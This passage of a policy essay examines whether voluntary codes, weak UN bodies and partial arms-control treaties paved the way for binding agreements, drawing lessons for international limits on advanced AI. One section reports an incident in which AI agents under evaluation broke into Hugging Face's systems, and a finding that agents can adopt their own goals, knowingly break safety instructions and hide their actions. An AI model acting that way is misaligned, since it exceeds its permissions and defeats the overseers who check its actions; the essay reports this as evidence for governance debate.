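Some supporters of gradual treaty-building accept part of Susskind's point. The Global Observatory's *How to Design an Effective Plastics Treaty in the Face of Uncertainty* (2025) recommends five features that make later strengthening easier: regular national reports, independent scientific bodies, a compliance committee, majority voting and a defined way to upgrade duties. But it warns that no amount of later strengthening can make up for an "anemic start". It also recommends including details of these features in the original text, because a conference that has to settle its voting rules by consensus may never agree on them.

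Evidence from Kummer Peiry gives some support to Villalobos and Maas's proposal for compulsory protocol talks with deadlines. She names five treaty negotiations that had deadlines and says four finished on time. But all five eventually produced a treaty, so they can't show how often talks miss their deadline and collapse.

### Voluntary codes that became law

Technical AI standards are more like voluntary codes than framework conventions. They give detailed instructions that no state is obliged to follow. Several international codes of this type later became binding.

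| Voluntary code or guidelines | Binding version | Years between them |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, 1985, and chemicals in trade, 1987 | Rotterdam Convention, 1998 | 13 and 11 |
| Hazardous waste (Cairo Guidelines), 1987 | Basel Convention, 1989 | 2 |
| Dangerous goods at sea, 1965 | Mandatory under the convention on safety at sea, 2004 | 39 |
| Safety in biotechnology, 1995 | Cartagena Protocol, 2000 | 5 |
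| Access to genetic resources, 2002 | Nagoya Protocol, 2010 | 8 |
| Ship recycling, 2003 | Hong Kong Convention, 2009 | 6 |

The chemicals codes are the incrementalists' best example. They set up a system of prior informed consent, under which a country can refuse imports of a listed hazardous chemical before anyone ships it. Two UN agencies ran the voluntary system, successfully in Kummer Peiry's judgement, and their staff used the codes to draft the treaty. Governments hadn't originally intended the codes to lead to a treaty. So a standard can become law even if its sponsors never announce that goal, although Bodansky and Diringer advise governments to announce it.

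However, the Rotterdam Convention made a procedure binding. That procedure protects countries that lack the means to assess every chemical, but it doesn't limit how much of a chemical the world makes. Exporters already knew the procedure, and making it compulsory required little further change. Turning an AI reporting format into a treaty obligation could be similarly useful without restricting any laboratory.

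The hazardous-waste case is weaker evidence than it looks that voluntary guidelines lead to binding treaties, because governments can't have tried out the Cairo Guidelines before deciding to make them binding. UNEP's governing council adopted the guidelines at the same time as it set up the group to negotiate the Basel Convention. Bodansky and Diringer date the guidelines to 1989 and describe the convention as following two years later. The correct dates, given by Kummer Peiry, are 1987 for the guidelines and 1989 for the convention.

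The pressure for the Basel Convention came from scandals. Newspapers were reporting that companies from rich countries were dumping toxic waste in poor ones, and one shipment from a Swiss-based company to Italy caused an uproar in 1986. The next year, Switzerland, Hungary and Senegal proposed treaty talks, which Switzerland helped pay for. Some of the treaty's principles came from the guidelines. This fits the idea that soft law prepares governments for a crisis, but it isn't much evidence on whether soft law builds trust.

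The maritime code, which sets rules for classifying, packing, labelling and stowing dangerous cargo, is the closest match to a technical standard. It began as a recommendation in 1965, many countries wrote it into their own law, and most of it became mandatory worldwide on 1 January 2004. Ships move between ports that all need to recognise the same labels, so states had good reason to follow the code long before they had to. This is close to the standards game, in which nobody gains by switching alone.

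The code also contained limits, such as which explosives may travel together, and making it mandatory gave those limits legal force. Making an AI management-system standard mandatory would not create comparable legal limits if the standard let each company choose its own risk tolerance.

In biotechnology and genetic resources, by contrast, developing countries demanded treaties because they considered the voluntary guidelines inadequate. The weak rules gave them something specific to complain about, whereas critics who worry that such rules reassure people would predict roughly the opposite. But the EU and many developing countries favoured a ban on trade in modified organisms, and the exporting countries got them to settle for a system of controls.

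### Codes that stayed voluntary

Kummer Peiry starts from existing treaties, so her list is bound to contain many codes that led to treaties. UNEP's 1981 environmental law programme gives a small sample chosen in advance. It named three priorities: the ozone layer, hazardous waste, and pollution of the sea from land. Governments negotiated global treaties on the first two but adopted non-binding guidelines on the third, which still has no global treaty devoted to it.

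Governments agreed on a set of non-binding forest principles in 1992 but have never followed them with a global forest treaty. Many countries have put parts of the World Health Organization's 1981 code on marketing breast-milk substitutes into national law, but the code remains voluntary internationally.

Some voluntary measures work well enough without a treaty. Bodansky and Diringer credit a UN General Assembly measure with greatly reducing the use of driftnets on the high seas. Counting only the codes that became law would therefore miss some successes. But voluntary measures alone would be less reliable for AI development, which is much easier to hide than a fishing fleet.

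A voluntary programme on mercury at first took the place of a treaty. In the early 2000s, some governments wanted a treaty and others opposed one. UNEP's governing council compromised on a programme of technical help, and a voluntary partnership followed in 2005. Treaty talks nevertheless began in 2010, after a new American administration had dropped its predecessor's opposition, and governments adopted the Minamata Convention in 2013. The voluntary programme may have delayed the treaty, although governments that opposed binding rules in 2003 might have blocked them even without it.

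### What separated the two groups

Kummer Peiry's account of what helped and hindered these negotiations is a practitioner's judgement, made after the outcomes were known, but it fits the cases fairly well. The codes that became law seem to have done so in two different ways.

The chemicals and maritime codes became law because compliance was already normal and useful to trade. The law made the codes enforceable and broadened their coverage, with little extra sacrifice. AI audit procedures, test formats and incident reports could follow the same path, perhaps within a decade, and governments would then have a binding agreement to point to.

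Agreements that imposed larger costs needed a powerful backer that wanted others bound. For ozone this was the United States, which had already restricted its own industry. For hazardous waste, public anger gave governments in both rich and poor countries a reason to act, though the members' later ban on exports from rich to poor countries, adopted in 1995, did not come into force until 2019. Affordable alternatives and money for developing countries also made agreement easier. Governments usually ended up with guidelines or a weakened treaty when the costs were high, when the damage fell mainly on weaker countries, or when a powerful coalition objected.

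A cap on advanced AI development would heavily burden the two countries best able to block it. Judging by this record, years of experience with a voluntary standard would probably matter less than whether one of them had restricted its own developers and wanted the other to do the same. The restriction might not have to be broad at first, since the American ban that helped start the process for CFCs applied only to aerosols.

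## International institutions designed without power to act

The voluntary codes on chemicals and dangerous cargo at least contained detailed instructions. Governments have also created international bodies and agreements that can't give any, because their founders excluded making or carrying out policy from the mandate. Dimitrov calls these "empty institutions".

An empty agreement contains no obligations that a country could break, so weak penalties alone don't make an institution empty. In an interview for The Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021), Dimitrov points out that hardly any environmental treaty punishes a country for breaking it, yet most countries comply with most of the treaties they join. The Kyoto Protocol had no fines, but it set targets that a country could miss.

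In Dimitrov's theory, governments use empty institutions to hide failure and to deflect pressure. If talks produce nothing, campaigners notice and keep pushing, whereas a new forum with an impressive name gives ministers a result to announce. An institution is a decoy when it deflects pressure. If somebody asks for a treaty years later, a government can reply that an international body already deals with the subject. An institution could easily do one without the other, because hiding failure has to work only for a few days of news coverage, while deflecting pressure has to work for years.

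Dimitrov (2005), in *Hostage to Norms*, also attributes a less cynical motive to governments. They expect one another to tackle environmental problems together, so none of them wants to walk away from failed talks, and they create a hollow body that everyone can join. Dimitrov also argues that hollow bodies feed scepticism about whether global governance works at all. If so, they might weaken demand for a treaty by discouraging people rather than reassuring them.

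Dimitrov observed 21 negotiating rounds over ten years and interviewed 44 diplomats and policymakers from 24 countries. This access is valuable because negotiators usually shut observers out of the real bargaining, and no government will announce that it wants a forum to be useless. But Dimitrov had served on the EU's climate delegation since 2009, and so wasn't a neutral judge of the motives of governments that opposed the EU. The three main cases are also all empty institutions, so they can't show how many weak bodies later become useful. The 1979 air-pollution convention, for example, had few firm duties at first, but its executive body could adopt binding cuts and did so within six years.

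### The UN Forum on Forests

Governments spent the 1990s trying and failing to agree on a treaty against deforestation. Canada and the European Union led the supporters. The United States and Brazil were the main opponents, and most developing countries sided with them.

As time ran out, the United States officially proposed a permanent international organisation for forests. Dimitrov, who was there, remembers an impressive speech about the value of forests. He says everyone else opposed the idea at first because they expected non-binding discussions to produce nothing. They eventually gave in, and the UN Forum on Forests was created in 2000.

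Delegates negotiated the forum's mandate word by word, and opponents of a treaty rejected terms such as "legally binding". The final mandate let the forum hold meetings and produce reports, but not make, carry out or fund forest policy.

Some supporters of a treaty also wanted the forum to be weak, which complicates the decoy theory. They reasoned that a moderately useful forum would make a treaty look unnecessary, while one that plainly failed would prove that only a treaty could work. Both sides helped weaken the forum for opposite reasons, so a weak mandate doesn't show whether the people who wrote it wanted to prevent a treaty or bring one about.

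The founding resolution did give the forum five years to consider recommending terms for a "legal framework" on forests, a phrase that avoided the word "binding". In 2007 governments instead adopted the "Non-legally binding instrument on all types of forests". There is still no forest treaty, so the supporters' gamble on failure hasn't worked either.

### The commission and the Copenhagen Accord

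Dimitrov's second case is the Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments created to follow up on the promises of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. It could review progress and make recommendations, but it had no power to make or carry out policy. Governments replaced it with another forum in 2013, after two decades.

The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 was a failed attempt at a decoy. According to Dimitrov, governments had agreed before the conference that it would impose no binding obligations. But 119 heads of state and government attended, and it would have been hard for them to leave without an agreement. The accord let each country list its own plans for emissions, and Dimitrov thinks a concerned citizen could easily have concluded from its grand name that governments had something in place.

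The conference convinced few people. Much of the press and most campaigners called it a failure, and pressure for a proper agreement continued. The forest forum had attracted much less attention, which may be why it worked better as a decoy. If so, governments would struggle to use a decoy for AI, because so many voters already worry about AI. But two cases are too few to establish that public attention makes decoys less effective, and voters' attention to AI could fade.

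### Did the forum prevent a treaty?

The forum can't have caused the failure of the 1990s talks, because it didn't exist until they were over. It could only have prevented a later attempt. Suppose that in 2000 a forest treaty had a 10 percent chance of success over the next decade. Even a perfect decoy could only have reduced that to zero, and in nine cases out of ten there would have been no treaty anyway. (The 10 percent is invented, but ten years of stalemate don't suggest a high number.)

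By comparison, treaty talks followed the voluntary mercury programme once the United States dropped its opposition, so a weak arrangement evidently doesn't prevent a treaty when a powerful opponent changes its mind. On forests, the opposing coalition was broader, and a treaty may also have been less necessary. Dimitrov says treaties matter most when countries depend on one another to solve a problem, and a country can protect its own forests alone. The forum may have made inaction more comfortable, but the opposition that existed before it is enough to explain why no treaty followed.

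Countries depend on each other much more with advanced AI than they did with forests, because a country that restrains its own laboratories is still exposed to the risks from those in other countries. Demand for a treaty should therefore be harder to deflect. But the leading countries would give up more by restraining themselves, so opponents of a treaty have a stronger reason to try to deflect that demand.

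Copenhagen raises the opposite possibility, that an agreement without real obligations can develop into one that has them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 kept Copenhagen's basic format, in which countries choose their own targets, but added a duty to submit a plan and make it more ambitious every five years. Dimitrov, who helped negotiate the Paris Agreement for the EU, says the EU had to fight very hard for this requirement. So although the format may have come from Copenhagen, the obligations were added in the Paris negotiations.

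Governments probably listed their own pledges at Copenhagen in 2009 because the United States had already rejected Kyoto's approach and they were looking for something it could join. If so, Copenhagen revealed the limits of what was possible but didn't create them. A less likely explanation is that the format itself was the problem, because it got governments used to choosing their own targets and made it harder to return to negotiated ones. That would be an example of baseline lock-in.

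An institution can crowd out stronger policy even if nobody intended it to. Dimitrov doesn't regard the Paris Agreement as clearly empty, since many governments sincerely wanted strong policy, but he says that countries such as Saudi Arabia or Russia could still use it as an excuse for weak policies at home. An institution intended as a decoy can also fail to work as one. Intent matters more for predicting whether governments will later strengthen the institution. Those that set it up to deflect pressure will resist strengthening it, while those that set it up in good faith might be glad to.

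### Four things to check

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any new international body. None is decisive alone.

1. Who proposed it? A proposal from an opponent of binding rules, made just as treaty talks fail, is suspicious.
2. What may it decide? A body that can adopt rules, or at least start negotiations on them, isn't empty.
3. Does anyone have to report to it? Compulsory reports let outsiders see who is doing badly, even if the body can't punish them.
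4. Can a review open binding talks? The forest forum had such a review and it achieved little, so a clause of this kind helps only if governments want to use it.

These questions apply to two new UN bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses research, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting open to all member states. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025) sets out both mandates.

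| | Forum on Forests | Scientific Panel on AI | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Proposal by the United States, which opposed a treaty | Commitment by UN members in the 2024 Global Digital Compact | Same as the Panel |
| What it may decide | No power to make, carry out or fund policy | The content of its own reports, which must be "non-prescriptive" | No rules; its co-chairs write a summary |
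| Reports from states or companies | Voluntary | None required | None required |
| Review | Could recommend terms for a legal framework within five years | The General Assembly may decide on its future in 2027 | Same, with "common understandings" as an input |

The AI bodies are as weak as the forest forum in their powers and reporting. Unlike the forum, they didn't replace a failed treaty. Governments had held no UN talks on a treaty limiting civilian AI, so the bodies couldn't have been created to hide the collapse of such talks. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. About six months later, Kratsios rejected global AI governance altogether at the New Delhi summit. An opponent who wanted to use the Dialogue to deflect calls for a treaty would have done better to praise it.

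One part of the drafting does resemble the forest negotiations. The United Nations' June 2025 draft, *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), mentioned the "non-military domain" only in describing the Global Digital Compact. By July, a revised draft on the United Nations website limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue themselves to that domain, and the final resolution kept the limit. A deal to limit dangerous AI would probably have to cover military laboratories, so it would need a different forum or a new mandate.

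### What the panel can do

The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They synthesise "existing research" in an annual report and may also write shorter briefs on particular themes. The resolution gives them no right to test AI models or to demand information from companies.

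It also gives governments no say over the Panel's wording, which is an advantage over the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC. Dimitrov recalls a 2007 meeting in Valencia where governments negotiated the final text of an IPCC report. Scientists were excited about a map showing how climate change would affect water supplies around the world, but Saudi Arabia objected, and after a day and a half of separate negotiations the map was left out. Under the AI resolution, governments appoint the Panel and can discuss its work with the co-chairs up to twice a year, but the Panel doesn't need their approval to publish.

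The Panel used this freedom in July 2026, when it released a preliminary report covering seven areas, from the science of AI to security and human rights. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science can't currently guarantee that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow.

In September the Panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), describes three conditions that researchers had long warned could lead to a loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three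 had come together in a real system. The Panel also found that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing.

The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which is normally the responsibility of governments rather than companies' compliance departments. The obvious conclusion would be to recommend a limit, but the Panel can't do so because it is a non-prescriptive body. Its brief reviews practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and leaves governments to choose among them.

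### What the dialogue has produced

The Dialogue looks more like the forest forum. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share best practices for up to two days a year. If it continues on those terms, it will have met for at most eight days by the end of 2029, the year the agreement is signed in Plan A. The UN Secretariat has to support it "within existing resources". The resolution's seven subjects for discussion include safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in countries' capacity, and the "interoperability and compatibility" of governance approaches, so rule convergence is explicitly part of its mandate. Limits on dangerous development are not on the list, though governments could raise them under the heading of safety.

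The first session was in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Guterres set out four priorities there, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency.

The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

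- AI has great promise for development, if governments weigh it against the risks and build up countries' capacity.
- Countries remain divided by unequal access to computing power, data and skills.
- Everyone involved with AI must consider human rights throughout its life cycle, and the protection of children in particular.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so cooperation should aim at "inclusive and interoperable approaches".

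The four areas in the co-chairs' summary include capacity but contain no prohibition and no call for binding rules, although campaigners had also asked for red lines. A report described in CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* called for the summary to include prohibitions, among them one on AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The co-chairs were recording what governments already agreed on, so the omission mainly shows that governments hadn't agreed on limits. They could just as easily have failed to agree without a Dialogue.

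The co-chairs also noted that views still differ on the "institutional forms of AI governance", according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. The centre's earlier *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum all participants will accept.

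The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task. Its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. If every government has to agree, a single government could block anything controversial. Climate negotiators adopted the Cancún agreements in 2010 over Bolivia's objection, but overruling the United States or China would have been much harder.

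The 2027 review is the closest the Dialogue comes to a route into binding talks. The General Assembly may decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue, and it could also change their terms. The resolution doesn't mention treaty negotiations as a possible next step, but the Assembly can start them without a special clause. The review will therefore be a better test of governments' intentions than the 2025 text. The Dialogue would be getting in the way of binding talks if a large group of states proposed talks on limits and opponents replied that the Dialogue already covered the subject, but not if opponents refused without giving that reason.

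### Bodies meant to inform

Defenders of the two bodies can say it is unfair to call them empty for lacking a power they were never meant to have. The Panel's co-chairs describe its report as a common baseline of evidence for all governments, including those of countries that don't develop AI, according to Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientific bodies of this kind can spur collective action if scientists find them credible and governments see them as legitimate.

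This defence is convincing in the Panel's case. Read literally, Dimitrov's definition would make any scientific advisory body an empty institution, and keeping scientists away from policy decisions is clearly meant to protect their independence. The Panel would be a decoy only if governments treated its research as a substitute for acting on it. So far the UN's leadership has urged them to act. When the preliminary report came out, Guterres told governments, "Do not wait", according to a transcript from the United Nations (2026), and in November he asked them for a framework within a year. But he leaves office at the end of 2026, and he was never able to make governments negotiate.

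It works less well for the Dialogue, because governments attend in their official capacity. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* also reports that one of the co-chairs said beforehand that the process should produce tangible outcomes. At an event held by the Global Network Initiative, the moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings such as the Dialogue can give direction "while regulation follows". The weak point is the assumption that regulation does follow. Governments have been meeting on forests since 2000, and those meetings have not produced binding rules.

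The Panel itself has pointed out the problem with taking as long over AI. According to its July press release, quoted by Xinhua, policymakers need evidence to govern the technology well, but if they wait for conclusive evidence they may have no time left to use it. Informing governments is therefore useful only if they have a forum where they can act on what they learn. The Dialogue can't yet be that forum, and the first scheduled opportunity to change its mandate is in September 2027.

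## What partial arms control agreements led to

Arms control is a closer match than environmental law for a limit on dangerous AI, because a government that secretly keeps working on a banned weapon may gain an advantage over every rival that stopped, while one that neglects its forests mostly damages its own country. Arms control also has its own history of partial agreements that were supposed to lead to fuller ones.

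| First step | Hoped-for next step | What followed | Years between | What decided it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial nuclear test ban, 1963 | A ban on all tests | Full ban signed in 1996, still not in force | 33 | End of the Cold War |
| Seismic experts' group, 1976 | A way to verify a full ban | Its design went into the 1996 treaty | 20 | The same |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), 1957 | Inspections that would stop the spread of the bomb | Compulsory inspections from 1970, stricter ones from 1997 | 13 and 40 | Superpower interest, then the discovery of Iraq's programme |
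| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Inspections to back the ban | Talks collapsed in 2001 | None after 54 | American rejection of the draft |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety, 1994 | Binding design duties | A non-binding declaration in 2015 | None after 32 | No consensus among members |
| Weapons convention, 1980 | A ban on landmines | A separate treaty in 1997 | 17 | Willing states left the forum |
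| Talks on autonomous weapons, 2014 | A binding protocol | A promise in 2026 of further talks | None after 12 | Russian and American opposition |

These cases are famous partly because each supports one side of the argument, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. They are more useful for working out what the first step contributed.

### The test ban that moved testing underground

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini Atoll with far more force than its designers expected, and Japanese fishermen nearby developed radiation sickness. Within weeks, India's prime minister called for a halt to testing. Dentists later found radioactive strontium in children's teeth. According to *Unfinished Business*, a history from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), the American, Soviet and British leaders all said at various times that they wanted a complete ban on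 testing.

The dispute was over underground tests, because earthquakes produce similar signals. Experts from both blocs met in Geneva in 1958 to discuss a monitoring network. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), estimates of how many suspicious tremors would still need a visit each year ranged from 20 (Soviet) to 100 (American). The Soviet government saw inspections as a cover for spying. Scientists at the American weapons laboratories then published ways to muffle an underground explosion. UNIDIR considers these studies deliberate attempts to undermine the talks. By early 1963 Washington wanted seven inspections a year and Moscow offered three. In August they gave up on the problem and, with Britain, banned tests everywhere except underground.

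According to UNIDIR's figures, the three countries had carried out about 524 tests by the end of 1962, and their total eventually reached roughly 1,790. Allowing for the American tests of early 1963, about 1,200 came after the treaty, more than twice as many as before it. The treaty looks better if the comparison starts from the burst of testing just before it, when the three countries set off 203 devices in 16 months. They averaged about 40 a year afterwards.

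The treaty largely ended fallout, although France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did little to restrain weapons development. NORSAR, a Norwegian research foundation that monitors seismic activity, notes that the United States exploded a device of nearly five megatons underground in 1971, with more than 300 times the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

UNIDIR argues that the Partial Test Ban Treaty made further disarmament harder. Campaigners had mobilised people around the danger to their health, and much of the pressure for a full ban disappeared once testing moved underground. This is probably the best historical example of a partial agreement weakening demand for a complete one. The treaty contained a real prohibition and its members complied with it, but it solved the part of the problem that voters could see. An AI agreement that effectively dealt with deepfakes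 and harm to children might also weaken demand for limits on the most advanced systems.

But there were other reasons for public attention to fade. Relations between the superpowers improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and the American peace movement turned to Vietnam. A full ban may not have been achievable in 1963, because opposition in the US military and Senate grew as a ban became more realistic. A more plausible missed opportunity was a partial treaty that also capped the size of underground tests, or suspended them while experts worked on verification. Negotiators had discussed a cap in the late 1950s, but the final text contained neither measure, only a statement in the preamble that the parties were determined to keep negotiating.

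In 1974, Washington and Moscow agreed to cap nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, or about ten Hiroshima bombs. The Swedish diplomat Alva Myrdal called the cap a sham meant to present an image of restraint. President Carter also thought it was too high and put his effort into a full ban instead. A companion treaty in 1976, on explosions for purposes such as excavation, showed that a weak limit can still come with valuable practice at inspection. It included on-site inspections, and the arms control scholar Nancy Gallagher describes the two agreements as a "dry run" in which the superpowers worked out how to balance the risk of cheating against the risk of spying.

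### Twenty years of practice on earthquakes

Two Swedish researchers left an expert meeting in 1973 convinced that occasional gatherings would never lead to anything concrete. Console, who took part in these meetings for Italy, says the two wanted a permanent group with a clear political mandate. Sweden proposed one, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Soviet experts weren't at the first session but had joined by the following summer.

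The Group of Scientific Experts was open about its goal. Its mandate and the opening summary of its 1984 report both refer to helping verify a comprehensive test ban. Bodansky and Diringer recommend this kind of openness, and here it didn't stop scientists from rival blocs from working together.

By March 1978 the group had designed a system of more than fifty seismic stations, a shared communications network, and international centres to process the data. NORSAR says the monitoring system of the 1996 treaty used the same basic design. The scientists tested it on earthquakes. In the first global test, in 1984, they exchanged mainly short numerical summaries, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was. In 1986 the Soviet government proposed sharing the full recordings, and scientists did so in the second test, in 1991. For the third, which began in 1995, a prototype data centre in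 Virginia ran continuously for five years and catalogued 99,212 events. More than 50 countries took part.

Monitoring earthquakes was good practice for detecting nuclear tests, because no government had a reason to hide an earthquake and the same instruments could detect both. After the Cold War, researchers compared the Norwegian array's recordings with American and Soviet test records and found that the array had registered every test, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Most cooperation on AI rules offers no comparable practice, because auditing paperwork takes different skills from searching for a hidden laboratory.

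The experts' work didn't make governments want a test ban. The 1969 Stockholm International Peace Research Institute study that Console describes had already found that seismologists could easily detect tests of ten kilotons or more anywhere in the world. Yet talks between the three original nuclear powers failed in 1980, four years after the experts' group began. Negotiations did not open until January 1994, after the Cold War had ended and Russia, France and the United States had suspended testing.

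Another cause was the 25-year limit on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries gave up the right to nuclear weapons. Sceptical negotiators had insisted that members decide after 25 years whether to extend the treaty. UNIDIR says the approaching decision in 1995 gave countries without nuclear weapons unprecedented leverage over those that had them, and a test ban was high on their list of demands. They had this leverage because they hadn't committed to the NPT permanently. Similarly, if trade officials concede recognition of AI tests before security officials can ask for anything in return, as some fear, an expiry date on the concession would preserve some leverage.

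The scientists probably helped most by speeding up the negotiations. Under the mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, diplomats had to take the group's work into account and set up a working group on verification at the start. They finished the treaty in under three years. That speed may have mattered a lot, because India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. If negotiators had needed another three years to design a monitoring network, there might have been no treaty.

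The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has still not taken effect. The first head of its organisation recalls in an anniversary book from the CTBTO (2013) that in 1996 he and his colleagues thought this would take a couple of years. The treaty requires ratification by 44 named countries with nuclear programmes or capabilities, and nine had not ratified it at the end of 2008. Indonesia has ratified since then, but Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. The monitoring network operates anyway, and from mid-1998 to the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. The treaty therefore has working verification and considerable influence on behaviour, but lacks the legal force its supporters wanted.

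### Nuclear inspections before and after Iraq

The IAEA was set up in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and make sure that countries didn't use its help to build weapons. At first its inspectors checked only the reactors and materials that governments had agreed to submit. The NPT, which took effect in 1970, required every member without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all its nuclear material.

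Incrementalists can reasonably claim this as a success. The treaty's negotiators could give the job to an inspectorate that already existed, and 13 years of experience had shown roughly what the job involved. But the decision to have a treaty came from Washington and Moscow. According to UNIDIR, the superpowers concluded in the mid-1960s that their own arsenals would be less valuable if many countries had nuclear weapons. They started pushing for an agreement in 1965 and submitted identical drafts in 1967. Other countries received a promise of access to nuclear energy and a vague commitment to disarmament.

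The inspections had a serious gap because inspectors mainly checked that a country's declared material was where the country said it was. In the 1980s they regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre and found the declared material in order, while Iraqi scientists worked on a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council imposed far more intrusive searches than any government would have accepted voluntarily.

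The agency then moved quite quickly, starting a programme to strengthen inspections in 1993. Its staff introduced some changes under their existing authority but needed governments' consent for the rest. In May 1997 the agency's board approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires countries to report on much more of their nuclear industry. It lets inspectors visit undeclared places, take environmental samples and arrive at 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site.

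The reform came 40 years after the agency's founding but only six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme. An experienced inspectorate helped to improve the rules after that shock. Governments had left the gap open through more than three decades of routine work, which supports the earlier point that smooth operation is weak evidence of how an institution will perform when somebody has something to hide.

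The protocol is also voluntary. About 140 countries have it in force, but Iran stopped applying it provisionally in 2021. The system mainly restrains countries that don't have nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they choose to offer. A limit on advanced AI would instead have to restrain the countries with the most advanced technology. So the history of safeguards is better evidence that the United States and China could agree to inspect other countries than that they would admit inspectors themselves.

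### A biological weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has unusually strict terms, prohibiting all development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. The convention gave Soviet leaders little reason to fear detection. In the restraint game, a government that can't be caught gains by cheating, no matter how much it values the future.

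Members tried to make up for the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of verification. In 1986 they agreed to exchange annual reports about their laboratories, although many never submitted one. A group of experts examined 21 possible verification measures in 1992 and 1993, and diplomats then spent several years drafting a protocol with inspections. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would miss cheats while exposing the secrets of biodefence programmes and drug companies. The talks collapsed, and the convention still has no verification system.

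As in the seismic case, a technical study came before negotiations and gave diplomats a list of options. The outcome differed partly because biology is harder to inspect. A bomb test shakes the ground thousands of kilometres away, but a biological weapons laboratory can be small and look like a vaccine plant. The American objection was partly about this difficulty.

It is less obvious that the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention crowded out a better treaty. The Soviet government was then resisting intrusive inspections of its nuclear tests and would almost certainly have refused them for its biological laboratories, so the likely alternative was no treaty. The convention may have caused some harm by giving its members false confidence, but the United States had already renounced biological weapons on its own in 1969.

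Agreeing first on biological weapons, the easier subject, didn't prevent a verified ban on chemical weapons later. Negotiators had originally discussed the two together, and some governments worried that splitting them would stall the chemical ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention included a promise to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, much like the promise in the test ban's preamble. This time governments kept it, after two decades. By the time the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, the Soviet Union had accepted on-site inspection in principle, and the chemical industry had helped negotiators work out how inspections could protect trade secrets. The convention has an inspectorate that routinely visits chemical plants.

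### Reactor safety after Fukushima

Governments can act quickly through an existing institution, as they did after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. Within five months, the IAEA's members had adopted two treaties, one on warning other countries about an accident and one on helping them deal with it. Neither set safety standards for reactors. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. Its duties are binding but mostly general, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports every three years.

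After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment that would create a more specific duty. New plants would have to be designed so that even a serious accident wouldn't contaminate the surrounding area for years, and the same aim would guide improvements to existing plants. Governments couldn't agree on the amendment at a conference in Vienna in February 2015, with the United States and Russia among the opponents. Instead, they unanimously adopted a declaration that restated much of the proposal as non-binding principles and asked members to report on how they were applying them.

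Here the weaker declaration directly replaced the stronger amendment at the same meeting. But the amendment's opponents could still have rejected it if no declaration had been available. The declaration crowded out the amendment only if some of them would otherwise have given way rather than leave Vienna with nothing, and there is little sign that they would have. The European Union had already written a similar safety objective into its own law in 2014, making it binding on its members. As advocates of starting small would expect, a group with shared institutions was able to adopt a binding rule when the wider membership was not.

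Peer review had been running for well over a decade by then. It probably taught governments more about one another's reactors, but the opponents were still unwilling to accept a duty that might require expensive work on old plants.

### Landmines and autonomous weapons

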